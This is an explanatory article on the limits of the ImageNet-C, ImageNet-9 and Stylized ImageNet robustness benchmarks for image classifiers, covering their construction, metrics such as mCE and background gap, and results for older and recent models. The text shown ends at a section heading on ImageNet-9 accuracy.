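# The limits of ImageNet-C, ImageNet-9 and Stylized ImageNet as robustness benchmarks, and the case for testing on generated images

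## What an image-classification robustness benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "backpack" or "suspension bridge". A robustness benchmark is a set of labelled pictures that show the same kinds of object as the classifier's training pictures but differ in background, surface, style or image quality. Researchers run the classifier on the set and count how often its label is right. A large fall from its usual score suggests that the classifier depends on something besides the object.

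Three well-known robustness benchmarks use altered photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and other corruptions, ImageNet-9 pastes objects onto different backgrounds, and Stylized ImageNet replaces textures. In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that these benchmarks cover too few kinds of variation and look unrealistic. They built a new test set from images that a generative model produced from written prompts.

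### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

In this literature, "ImageNet" nearly always means the smaller set used in an annual competition that began in 2010, rather than the full collection of about 14 million images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes this smaller set, which has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training photographs, 50,000 validation photographs and 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers keep hidden. The classes come from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and no class contains another. Some classes are broad and others very specific, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers found candidate photographs by entering each class's names into search engines in several languages, then paid crowd workers to vote on whether each photograph showed the object. Most published scores are measured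 on the validation photographs.

The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images on which the classifier's best guess matches the label. Older papers often give top-5 error instead, which *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) defines as the share of images whose true class is missing from the five best guesses. Differences between accuracies are in percentage points, each equal to 500 photographs on the validation set. A fall from 80% to 60% is 20 points, although the classifier has lost a quarter of its correct answers.

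### The models

For most of the 2010s the leading classifiers were convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image in layer after layer. Adding layers eventually stopped helping. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain network of 34 layers made more errors than one of 18, even on its own training data. Their solution, the ResNet, adds shortcut connections that carry a block's input x around the block and add it to the block's output F(x). The result is F(x) + x, so the block only has to learn a correction to its input. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell from 28.5% to 25.0%. The number in a name such as ResNet-50 is the number of layers.

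The vision transformer, described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), cuts an image into square patches instead of sliding filters over it. It turns each patch into a list of numbers and feeds the sequence to a transformer, the kind of network that language models use for words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. In a name such as ViT-L/16, "L" stands for the Large size and 16 for the width of a patch. These models did slightly worse than comparable ResNets when trained on ImageNet alone, but better when trained on 14 to 300 million images.

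*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, which learns from text paired with images instead of from ImageNet's labels. It was trained on 400 million such pairs from the internet. One network turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), a second does the same for the text, and training moves the vectors of true pairs together and those of false pairs apart. To classify a photograph, a researcher puts each class name into a sentence such as "A photo of a backpack", computes a vector for each of the 1,000 sentences, and picks the class whose vector is closest in direction to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses none of ImageNet's training examples. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet this way, matching the original ResNet-50. The wording of the sentences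 has some effect, partly because class names can be ambiguous (in ImageNet, "crane" can mean the machine or the bird). Averaging over 80 sentence templates instead of using one added 3.5 percentage points.

Vision-language models such as LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and the recent GPT models accept an image with a question and reply in free text, so evaluators have to convert the reply into a class before they can measure accuracy. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to do this in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*. One asks an open question and matches the reply to the nearest class name, another offers a few options, and a third puts all 1,000 names in the prompt. On the same photographs and labels, LLaVA-OneVision scored 62.0% with the open question and 43.4% with the full list. Multiple choice gave inflated scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested LLaVA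 and MiniGPT-4 with two options, the true class and the wrong class that CLIP rated most likely. Random guessing scores 50% on that task and 0.1% on the 1,000-way task, so scores from the two do not belong in one ranking.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) measured the top-1 accuracy of several models on ImageNet's original labels. EVA-02, a vision transformer tuned on ImageNet, scored 91.3%. The largest SigLIP 2, a newer model of the CLIP type, scored 86.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 72.5%. Part of GPT-5.4's deficit comes from the labels, as explained below.

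### Distribution shift and nuisances

Zhang and colleagues use the example of a backpack in a wheat field. A model may have learned from photographs of backpacks on hikers' shoulders, classroom floors and shop shelves, but it should still recognize this one. The background is a nuisance, a property of the image that should not change the label, and so are the texture (a knitted backpack) and the material (a leather one). A difference between the images a model learned from and those it meets in testing is called a distribution shift. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) separates shifts that introduce new classes from shifts that introduce a new domain. Robustness benchmarks deal with new domains, such as a wheat field behind an object from a familiar class.

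Calling the background a nuisance is partly a decision about what a classifier ought to do. Objects in ordinary photographs tend to appear in their usual places, so using the surroundings makes a classifier more accurate. When Volkov and colleagues cropped each validation photograph tightly around its largest labelled object, EVA-02's accuracy fell by about 11 points, though cropping also changes how large the object appears. A classifier that relies on the surroundings is more likely to make mistakes when they are misleading.

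### Natural and synthetic test sets

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if somebody modified existing images to test robustness. Natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and ObjectNet, whose makers had people photograph household objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-C and Stylized ImageNet are synthetic. Images from a generative model fit neither definition exactly, since there is no original to modify, but Zhang and colleagues class them as synthetic, which is reasonable because no camera recorded the scene.

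The most obvious reason to prefer synthetic images is that they cost less. ObjectNet took 5,982 workers, whereas a script can blur 50,000 photographs without any. Nobody has to label the new images either, because a blurred photograph keeps its original label and a generated image takes its label from the prompt. Synthetic images also give experimenters more control. Two photographs of backpacks from different homes differ in light, angle, clutter and the backpack itself, so nobody can tell which difference caused an error. When an experimenter blurs one photograph, any change in the classifier's answer comes from the blur.

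Generated images allow less control over what changes from one image to the next. Changing a prompt from "a backpack in a classroom" to "a backpack in a wheat field" will usually change the backpack, its pose and the lighting as well as the background.

### Why raw accuracy misleads

Ranking models by their accuracy on a shifted test set can confuse robustness with general accuracy. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A scores 80% on the ordinary test set and 75% on the shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. B is one point more accurate on the shifted set, but it lost 14 points to the shift and A lost only 5. B may lead on the shifted set only because it is a better classifier in general.

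Ranking by the size of the drop is not quite right either, because a typical drop varies with the starting accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect. They call the difference effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test set, acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted set, and β is the baseline, the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same acc₁ tend to reach. If, for example, β is 68% for a model with an acc₁ of 80% and 80% for a model with an acc₁ of 90%, then A has an effective robustness of +7 points and B of −4. A model whose shifted accuracy is typical for its acc₁ has a ρ near zero.

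Taori and colleagues derived the baseline from 78 models trained only on ImageNet's training set, with no special method for robustness. They converted each accuracy p to log(p / (1 − p)), which stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to gain. They then fitted a straight line to the converted accuracies and converted back. The line fits almost perfectly for ImageNetV2 but less well for a set of video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly, so ρ is less meaningful there.

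A high ρ can also be worthless, because a training method might lower a model's accuracy on both sets and still leave it above the line. Taori and colleagues add a second quantity for this case, relative robustness, which is the shifted accuracy with the method minus the shifted accuracy without it. A useful method raises both ρ and relative robustness.

CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet can improve without its accuracy on shifted test sets improving. On seven natural test sets, Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models shrank the usual gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. When they then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training photographs, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, equal to several years of progress on that benchmark. But average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly, and most of the effective robustness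 disappeared.

Newer papers may define "effective robustness" differently. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses it to mean shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, which requires no baseline and would give A 0.94 and B 0.84.

### Four questions for any benchmark

A score on a robustness benchmark is useful to the extent that the test set covers varied conditions, each label is correct, one can trace a failure to a single cause, and the score predicts a model's behaviour on photographs.

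Coverage matters because a classifier that is robust to one nuisance factor may not be robust to another. A classifier that handles blur may still fail to recognize a backpack in a wheat field, and a test set of only blurred images would not reveal that failure. Limited coverage is Zhang and colleagues' main criticism of the older test sets.

ImageNet-C reuses the photographs in ImageNet's validation set and carries over every wrong label. Volkov and colleagues relabelled the whole set with trained annotators and suggestions from models. They put the share of wrong labels at about 12% and found that a third of the photographs show objects of more than one class. The organisers of the ImageNet challenge had found far fewer errors, five in the 1,500 test images they checked by hand. Some errors take expertise to spot. The annotators identified a "Saharan horned viper" as a sidewinder after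 tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah.

Label errors also don't affect all models' scores equally. With the corrected labels, GPT-5.4 gained 5.1 points and EVA-02 gained almost nothing, probably because a model tuned on ImageNet's labels also learns their mistakes. (The new scoring is also more lenient, because it accepts any valid label for a photograph with several.) Natural test sets contain label errors too. Volkov and colleagues found that when GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 agree on an image, the official label differs from theirs 11.2% of the time on ImageNetV2, against 4.7% on ImageNet with corrected labels. They treat the excess as a lower bound on mislabelling, which assumes that the two models are no more likely to make the same mistake on the new photographs. That assumption is reasonable for ImageNetV2 but doubtful for any test set that its makers filtered for difficulty.

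Tracing a classifier's failure to one factor requires comparing images that differ in little else. Altering a photograph can introduce other differences, such as a visible cut edge around an object pasted onto a new background. The classifier may then fail because of the edge, but the benchmark will count the error as a failure on backgrounds.

Prediction is the hardest of the four to establish because it requires results for the same models on real photographs, which synthetic images were supposed to make unnecessary. Taori and colleagues made this comparison for the altered-photograph tests of 2020 and found at most a weak link between results on those tests and results on real photographs.

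## ImageNet-C: fifteen pixel-level corruptions

People recognize objects in noisy, blurred or badly compressed pictures with little trouble. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to measure how well classifiers do the same. They also wanted every researcher to test on the same images, so that nobody could pick the corruptions their own method handled best.

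Most work on robustness at the time dealt with adversarial examples, images that somebody has altered slightly in whatever way most confuses a particular classifier. Adversarial robustness is about the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich defined corruption robustness as an average:

R(f) = E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

R(f) is the probability that classifier f gives the right label y to a photograph x after a randomly drawn corruption c. Ideally, each corruption would count in proportion to how often it occurs in the world. ImageNet-C counts them all equally, although changes in brightness are surely far more common than heavy impulse noise.

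### How the images are made

The benchmark has 15 corruptions in four groups.

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light), impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels, as from bit errors) |
| Blur | defocus blur, frosted glass blur, motion blur (the camera moves quickly), zoom blur (the camera moves towards the object) |
| Weather | snow, frost (ice crystals on the lens), fog, brightness (as daylight varies) |
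| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation (small regions stretch or shrink), pixelation, JPEG compression |

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied each of the 15 corruptions at five severities to the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, producing 75 versions of each photograph and 3.75 million images in total. The mildest versions can look almost normal, while the most severe can hide the object. Where possible, they added random variation within each severity, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

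Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark was meant to test models on corruptions absent from their training data. They supplied four others for use during development: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012, misclassifies 92.3% of the images with impulse noise but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's:

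CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

E(f, s, c) is the top-1 error of model f on corruption c at severity s, and both sums run over the five severities. Suppose a model's errors on one corruption are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 70, 80, 90, 95 and 98%. The sums are 250 and 433, so the model's corruption error is 250/433, or 58%. The mean of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE.

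A model can get a low mCE just by being accurate in general. Relative mCE tries to remove this advantage by subtracting each model's error on clean photographs first:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%. If the model in the example has a clean error of 24%, the sums shrink to 130 and 215.5, and the model's relative corruption error is 60%. Averaging over the 15 corruptions gives the relative mCE. Unlike effective robustness, the relative mCE doesn't account for how the typical drop in accuracy varies with starting accuracy.

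mCE measures a model's error relative to AlexNet's, which averages about 79%, so ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% corresponds to an average error of about 61%. Papers on ImageNet-C sometimes report mCE and sometimes average error, and the two are easy to confuse.

### What the first results showed

Clean error fell from 43.5% with AlexNet to 23.9% with ResNet-50, and mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but relative mCE rose slightly, from 100% to 105.0%. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that several years of better architectures had made classifiers more accurate but not much more robust to corruption.

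Some other designs did better. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers, made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6%) but had a lower mCE (73.4%). ResNeXt-101, a large network, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%. Clean accuracy did not fully determine the score, so the benchmark gave researchers something new to improve.

The results also show why a corruption test needs variety. When Hendrycks and Dietterich cleaned each image with a noise-removal filter before classifying it, ResNet-50's mCE rose to 82.1%. They suspected the filter had removed fine detail from images that weren't noisy. A test with only noisy images might have made the filter look like an improvement.

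### The object and the scene never change

All 75 corrupted versions of a photograph show the same object, made of the same material, from the same angle and in the same place. The snow corruption, for example, draws snow over a photograph of a backpack on a classroom floor, but it doesn't move the backpack outdoors.

This is partly deliberate, since it lets a researcher trace a new error to the corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich aimed to test robustness to poor image quality, which the benchmark covers fairly broadly. The score is misleading when people treat it as a measure of general robustness.

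Hendrycks and Dietterich themselves described a failure that ImageNet-C can't detect. They adapted ImageNet classifiers to recognize 25 broad categories, such as "bird", using only some subtypes of each. The classifiers did noticeably worse on subtypes absent from their training data, such as other species of bird. ImageNet-C has no new subtypes because it reuses ImageNet's validation photographs.

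### Training can drift towards the test

The list of corruptions is short and public. Researchers often improve robustness by training on randomly altered copies of images, a method called data augmentation, and these alterations may resemble the test corruptions without being identical to them.

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) found that simple augmentation could compete with most specialised methods. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 39.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly. Further training with speckle noise, one of the four development corruptions, raised this to 46.4%, better than almost every earlier method in the comparison.

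Training with Gaussian noise of a well-chosen strength gave 49.4% accuracy on ImageNet-C, but Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's corruptions. Rusak and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy without the three noise corruptions. On the remaining 12, which cover blur, weather and digital corruptions, it still rose from 42.3% to 47.1%.

It is hard to say when a training augmentation is too close to the test corruptions. AugMix, which mixes several randomly altered versions of each training image, excludes operations such as contrast and brightness because ImageNet-C includes them, but it keeps "posterize", which reduces the number of colour levels. Rusak and colleagues pointed out that posterized images look similar to those with ImageNet-C's JPEG corruption.

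Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) studied this problem in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*. They first trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, with different augmentations, none of which was motion blur. Networks trained on geometric changes did much better on motion-blurred images, while those trained on colour changes did not improve. This is probably because the geometric augmentations overlaid shifted copies of an image, which looks a lot like blur.

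#### Minimal sample distance

To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues used a network trained in the ordinary way. For an image x, let h(x) be the vector in the network's last hidden layer, just before it chooses a class. They described a transformation t by the average change it causes in this vector:

v(t) = meanₓ [h(t(x)) − h(x)]

Two transformations are similar if they move the vectors in a similar way, even if their code has nothing in common. An augmentation scheme can produce thousands of different transformations, however, and Mintun and colleagues compared the corruption only with the nearest one:

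MSD = min over a in A of ‖ v(a) − mean over c in C of v(c) ‖

A is a random sample of the scheme's augmentations (100,000 in the main experiment), and C is a sample of 100 instances of the corruption. MSD stands for minimal sample distance.

They used the minimum because a network can learn from rare examples. When they trained on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested on impulse noise, the error stayed low until the share of impulse noise in training was nearly zero. MSD also stayed small as that share fell, but the distance between the averages of the two distributions grew steadily, so it predicted the error poorly.

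Mintun and colleagues then took nine simple image operations and trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations. On 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6, where 1 would mean that the 512 schemes ranked in the same order on both. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it varies so much from photograph to photograph. If a scheme could produce something close to a corruption, the network trained with it usually did well on that corruption.

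#### ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, blurs, colour distortions and added noise. They assembled many candidate sets that were about as hard as ImageNet-C for a model with ordinary training, and kept the 10 corruptions that contributed most to a set's distance from ImageNet-C. They compared averages here instead of using MSD because they were comparing corruptions with other corruptions. They fixed the procedure before looking at any augmentation method's scores.

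The new set, usually written with a bar over the C, includes a checkerboard pattern, sparkles and concentric waves. The table gives plain error rates for ResNet-50 models, averaged over corruptions and severities. The last two columns give the baseline's error minus each model's error.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar |
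|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Baseline | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Training on Stylized ImageNet | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, matched AugMix on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, it lost most of its advantage over the baseline, while AugMix kept more than half. DeepAugment, which distorts an image's representation inside a neural network, also kept more than half, with or without AugMix. Mintun and colleagues noted that methods with a broader range of alterations generally held up better. This fits their explanation, because a broader range is more likely to include something close to an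 unfamiliar corruption.

The remaining gains vary widely by corruption. DeepAugment with AugMix cut the error on one wave-like noise by 31 points, but on "inverse sparkles" by only about 2. If the new set had left out just the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's error would have been 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for the baseline and 54.3% for AugMix. With so few corruptions, the choice of one or two can change which method seems to work.

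The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general. The baseline's error is nearly equal on both sets, and three of five models whose robustness does not come mainly from augmentation did better on the new one. Error fell from 44.5% on ImageNet-C to 41.1% on the new set for a small vision transformer, from 44.4% to 41.6% for ResNeSt-50, a variant of ResNet, and from 55.7% to 53.4% for EfficientNet-B0. It rose by 0.1 and 1.1 points for the other two. Five models are a small sample, but neither rise is close to the 3 to 7 points seen in most of the augmented models.

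The evidence for the explanation is weaker for Stylized ImageNet. Training on it is too complicated for the distance measure, and Mintun and colleagues suggested that it may mainly help with fine-grained corruptions, which are rarer in the new set. The measure also wrongly placed one of the new noises far from ImageNet-C, even though that noise is conceptually similar to impulse noise.

Mintun and colleagues compared the augmentations to a training set and the corruptions to a test set. Seen this way, ImageNet-C has only 15 test examples, and researchers have looked at all of them. The four development corruptions don't solve the problem, because they resemble the other 15. ImageNet-C-bar, a second set of corruptions dissimilar to the first, helps, and researchers still use it. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, tests a new robustness method on both sets. But ImageNet-C-bar is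 public too, and its corruptions are just as low-level.

### JPEG compression changes the results

Hendrycks and Dietterich released the images as lightly compressed JPEG files. They pointed out that an image with Gaussian noise therefore also has a little JPEG compression. Testers can instead run the corruption code during the test and pass each image to the model without saving it as a JPEG.

Compression can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compares the two procedures for an InceptionV3 convolutional network trained on images with Gaussian noise. At the highest severity of Gaussian noise, the network classified 57% of the uncompressed images correctly but only 10% of the released files. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. In one example, compression changed the network's answer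 from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine".

The compression can also change how effective a training method appears. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, noise training raised the network's accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on uncompressed images, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the released JPEG files. One plausible reason is that the network had learned to ignore noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel, and JPEG compression disturbs that independence.

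Researchers use different procedures. Rusak and colleagues used the released files, as the benchmark's makers advise, so that others could reproduce their results. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions during the test, and Taori and colleagues treated the two versions as separate tests. Rusak and colleagues report an error of 51.7% for AugMix, while Mintun and colleagues report 49.2%, and some of that difference may come from the compression. A difference of a few points between papers is therefore weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

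### Scores of models from 2025 and 2026

The best recent scores come from large image encoders, networks that turn an image into a vector for other programs to use. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a 7-billion-parameter encoder trained on unlabeled images and compares it with other models. Each encoder was kept fixed, and only a simple classifier was trained on its vectors, using ImageNet's training photographs. The table also includes ResNet-50's original result.

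| Model | Year | Accuracy on clean ImageNet | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) | mCE if corruption caused no extra errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 76.1% | 76.7 | 30.9 |
| Franca | 2025 | 84.8% | 40.0 | 19.7 |
| Web-DINO | 2025 | 85.9% | 31.2 | 18.2 |
| SigLIP 2 | 2025 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 14.1 |
| DINOv2 | 2023 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| PEcore | 2025 | 89.3% | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 15.0 |

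The last column shows the lowest mCE each model could reach without improving on clean photographs, which is the mCE it would have if it made the same share of errors on every corruption as on clean images. Based on AlexNet's published errors, this is about 1.29 times the model's clean error. ResNet-50 was 46 points above this level, and DINOv3 is less than 5 points above it.

This comparison assumes that the recent scores are mCE values. They probably are, but the results table in *DINOv3* marks them only as "lower is better". If they are, DINOv3 misclassifies about 15% of corrupted images, against 11.6% of clean ones. If they are plain error rates, it misclassifies 19.6% of corrupted images, and corruption raises its error rate by 8 points instead of about 4. Either way, most of its errors on ImageNet-C would remain if the corruptions were removed. Some of those errors come from wrong labels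 in the validation set, so greater robustness cannot fix them.

Progress has been quick. *DINOv2* (2023) reports 45.3 for OpenCLIP ViT-G/14, a large CLIP-type model, though it was tested at a lower image resolution. Smaller models could still improve a lot. *Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (2026) reports 42.5 for CPolyNeXt-L, a new network with 57 million parameters, and 42.6 for an existing one with 99 million.

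*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argued that scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off, and that the training images of web-scale models already include blur, noise and compression. That is right about the best models, but the benchmark can still distinguish between large encoders. PEcore and SigLIP 2 are almost equally accurate on clean images but differ by 7 points on ImageNet-C.

It's less clear that this separation is useful for anything besides image quality. DINOv2 beats SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-C, 24.1 to 30.0 (lower is better). But on ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in varied scenes, SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2, 78.6% to 66.4%. Someone who used ImageNet-C to choose between them for use in cluttered homes would pick the wrong model.

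The highest severity largely determines how much of the remaining error a better model could remove. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. Studies of test-time adaptation, in which a model adjusts to the test images as it receives them, usually report results only for severity 5, as *WISE-ATTA* (2026) does. Both papers use ImageNet-C, but they have no corrupted images in common. Severity 5 leaves more room for improvement, but some of its images may no longer contain enough information to support the label.

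A model can also have unstable output even if it classifies corrupted images accurately. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much everyday edits, such as JPEG compression and changes in brightness or contrast, alter the vectors that six models from OpenAI and Meta produce. They found that the models were generally not robust to the nine kinds of edit tested, and that the edits also reduced accuracy in tasks that used the vectors. A vector can change a lot without changing the predicted class, so a model with this weakness can still score well on ImageNet-C. The instability matters more for programs that compare the vectors directly, for instance to find copies of an image.

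## ImageNet-9: objects cut out and pasted onto other backgrounds

ImageNet-C keeps every object on its original background. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs. They wanted to measure how much classifiers rely on the background, and to see what happens when the background is typical of the wrong class.

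### The nine classes and the variants

ImageNet-9 groups 370 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes into nine broad ones: dog (116 of the original classes), bird (52), vehicle (42), reptile (36), carnivores other than dogs (35), insect (27), musical instrument (26), primate (20) and fish (16). Xiao and colleagues merged the classes because they needed photographs with bounding boxes (rectangles that annotators draw around objects), and too few ImageNet photographs have them to keep the original classes. Each broad class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images, which makes 4,050 test images in total.

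Besides the unmodified photographs, called Original, there are seven variants.

| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Only-BG-B | black rectangle in its place | its own |
| Only-BG-T | covered with a repeated strip of background | its own |
| No-FG | black silhouette in its place | its own |
| Only-FG | unchanged | black |
| Mixed-Same | unchanged | from another photograph of the same broad class |
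| Mixed-Rand | unchanged | from a photograph of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | unchanged | from the next class in a fixed order |

Xiao and colleagues cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings without a hand-drawn outline. They kept only photographs with exactly one bounding box. They checked the test images by hand and removed cut-outs that missed the object or included a lot of background.

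The new backgrounds in the three Mixed variants come from Only-BG-T. To make them, Xiao and colleagues took the largest strip of each photograph outside the object's bounding box and repeated it over the area where the object had been. They avoided neural networks that fill such holes more realistically, because a network might have learned to fill a hole in a flower with an insect.

### The background gap

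The benchmark's main score is the difference between two accuracies:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classified 82.3% of the Mixed-Same images correctly and 76.3% of the Mixed-Rand images, so its background gap is 6.0 percentage points. A classifier that ignored backgrounds would have a gap of about zero. The table gives results from 2020 for five networks trained on ImageNet.

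| Model | ImageNet | Original | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileNet-v3 | 67.9% | 91.0% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 77.2% | 95.6% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 11.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6% | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Wide ResNet-50x2 | 78.5% | 95.8% | 81.7% | 73.0% | 8.7 |
| DPN-92 | 80.0% | 96.8% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

Researchers still use these image sets. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) paired Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand images of the same object to study how long a background's influence persists inside a network. The object's pixels, size and position are the same in both images, but the background differs.

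A small gap can also come from a poor classifier. When Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand images, whose backgrounds carry no information about the label, its gap disappeared (71.3% on Mixed-Same and 71.5% on Mixed-Rand). The same network trained on ordinary photographs had a gap of 20.2 points. But the network trained on Mixed-Rand classified only 73.2% of the Original test photographs correctly, against 86.0% for the other, because it had lost the background as a cue, which is useful in ordinary photographs.

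### How much backgrounds help and mislead

Classifiers can learn a lot from backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues trained networks on the three kinds of image without an object and tested them on the Original photographs. These networks were right 42% to 49% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing.

Some of that accuracy comes from traces of the object:

- **Shape.** The black area in No-FG images has the object's outline. A ResNet-50 trained on a larger set of ordinary photographs from the nine classes scored 55.8% on No-FG, but only 34.0% when a plain rectangle hid the object.
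- **Size.** The rectangle itself shows roughly how big the object was. A network trained only on objects against black, which had never seen a background, still classified about 23% of the background-only images correctly.
- **Leftover objects.** ImageNet's boxes are sometimes incomplete. *Time for a Background Check!* (2020) gives the example of a photograph of several ants in which the annotators boxed only some of them. Xiao and colleagues removed such images from the test set by hand but not from the training set.

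The true contribution of backgrounds is therefore probably somewhat lower than 42% to 49%, though still well above chance.

Xiao and colleagues also estimated how often a classifier needs the background. The network trained on the Original photographs classified about 35% of test images correctly in full but incorrectly with a random background (Mixed-Rand). This figure is probably too high, because it includes failures caused by the pasting. The same network lost 12 points between Original and Mixed-Same, where the new background comes from the right class. Backgrounds rarely did harm in unmodified photographs. The network recognized the object on a random background but gave the full photograph the same wrong class as its background alone in only about 3% of cases.

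A deliberately chosen background can cause many more errors. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier predict the background's class. The background of a single photograph made it label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. As with adversarial examples, the 87.5% is a worst-case result, and the gap is a better guide to how often an arbitrary background causes an error.

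### The gap in better and newer models

More accurate classifiers tend to have smaller gaps, though the ResNet-50 in the table above has a smaller gap than two more accurate networks. More accurate classifiers also do better on images with no object, so they are better at using backgrounds even though they depend on them less.

The gap also depends on the training data. A ResNet-50 trained only on photographs from the nine broad classes had a gap of 14.3 points, more than twice that of the ImageNet-trained version. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations they suspected for the difference, ImageNet's finer classes and its larger size. Finer classes reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and more photographs hardly changed it.

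*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) scored 326 models on "object focus", which is based on the same kind of background swap, and found that the score rises with ImageNet accuracy. ResNet-50 scored 0.93, a large CLIP model 0.94 and EVA-02 0.97. ResNet-50's Mixed-Rand accuracy divided by its Mixed-Same accuracy in the table above is also 0.93, so the score is probably this ratio. If so, EVA-02 loses only about 3% of its correct answers when the background's class changes, and ImageNet-9 leaves little room to show further improvement.

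Newer models still rely on backgrounds. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto backgrounds at different distances from the object's class. Two classes count as close if trained classifiers represent them similarly. Across 35 models, including vision transformers and CLIP, accuracy fell by 9 to 19 points from the closest backgrounds to the most distant. Mixed-Rand averages over near and distant backgrounds, so it can't show this gradual decline.

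### Why ImageNet-9 accuracy can exceed ImageNet accuracy

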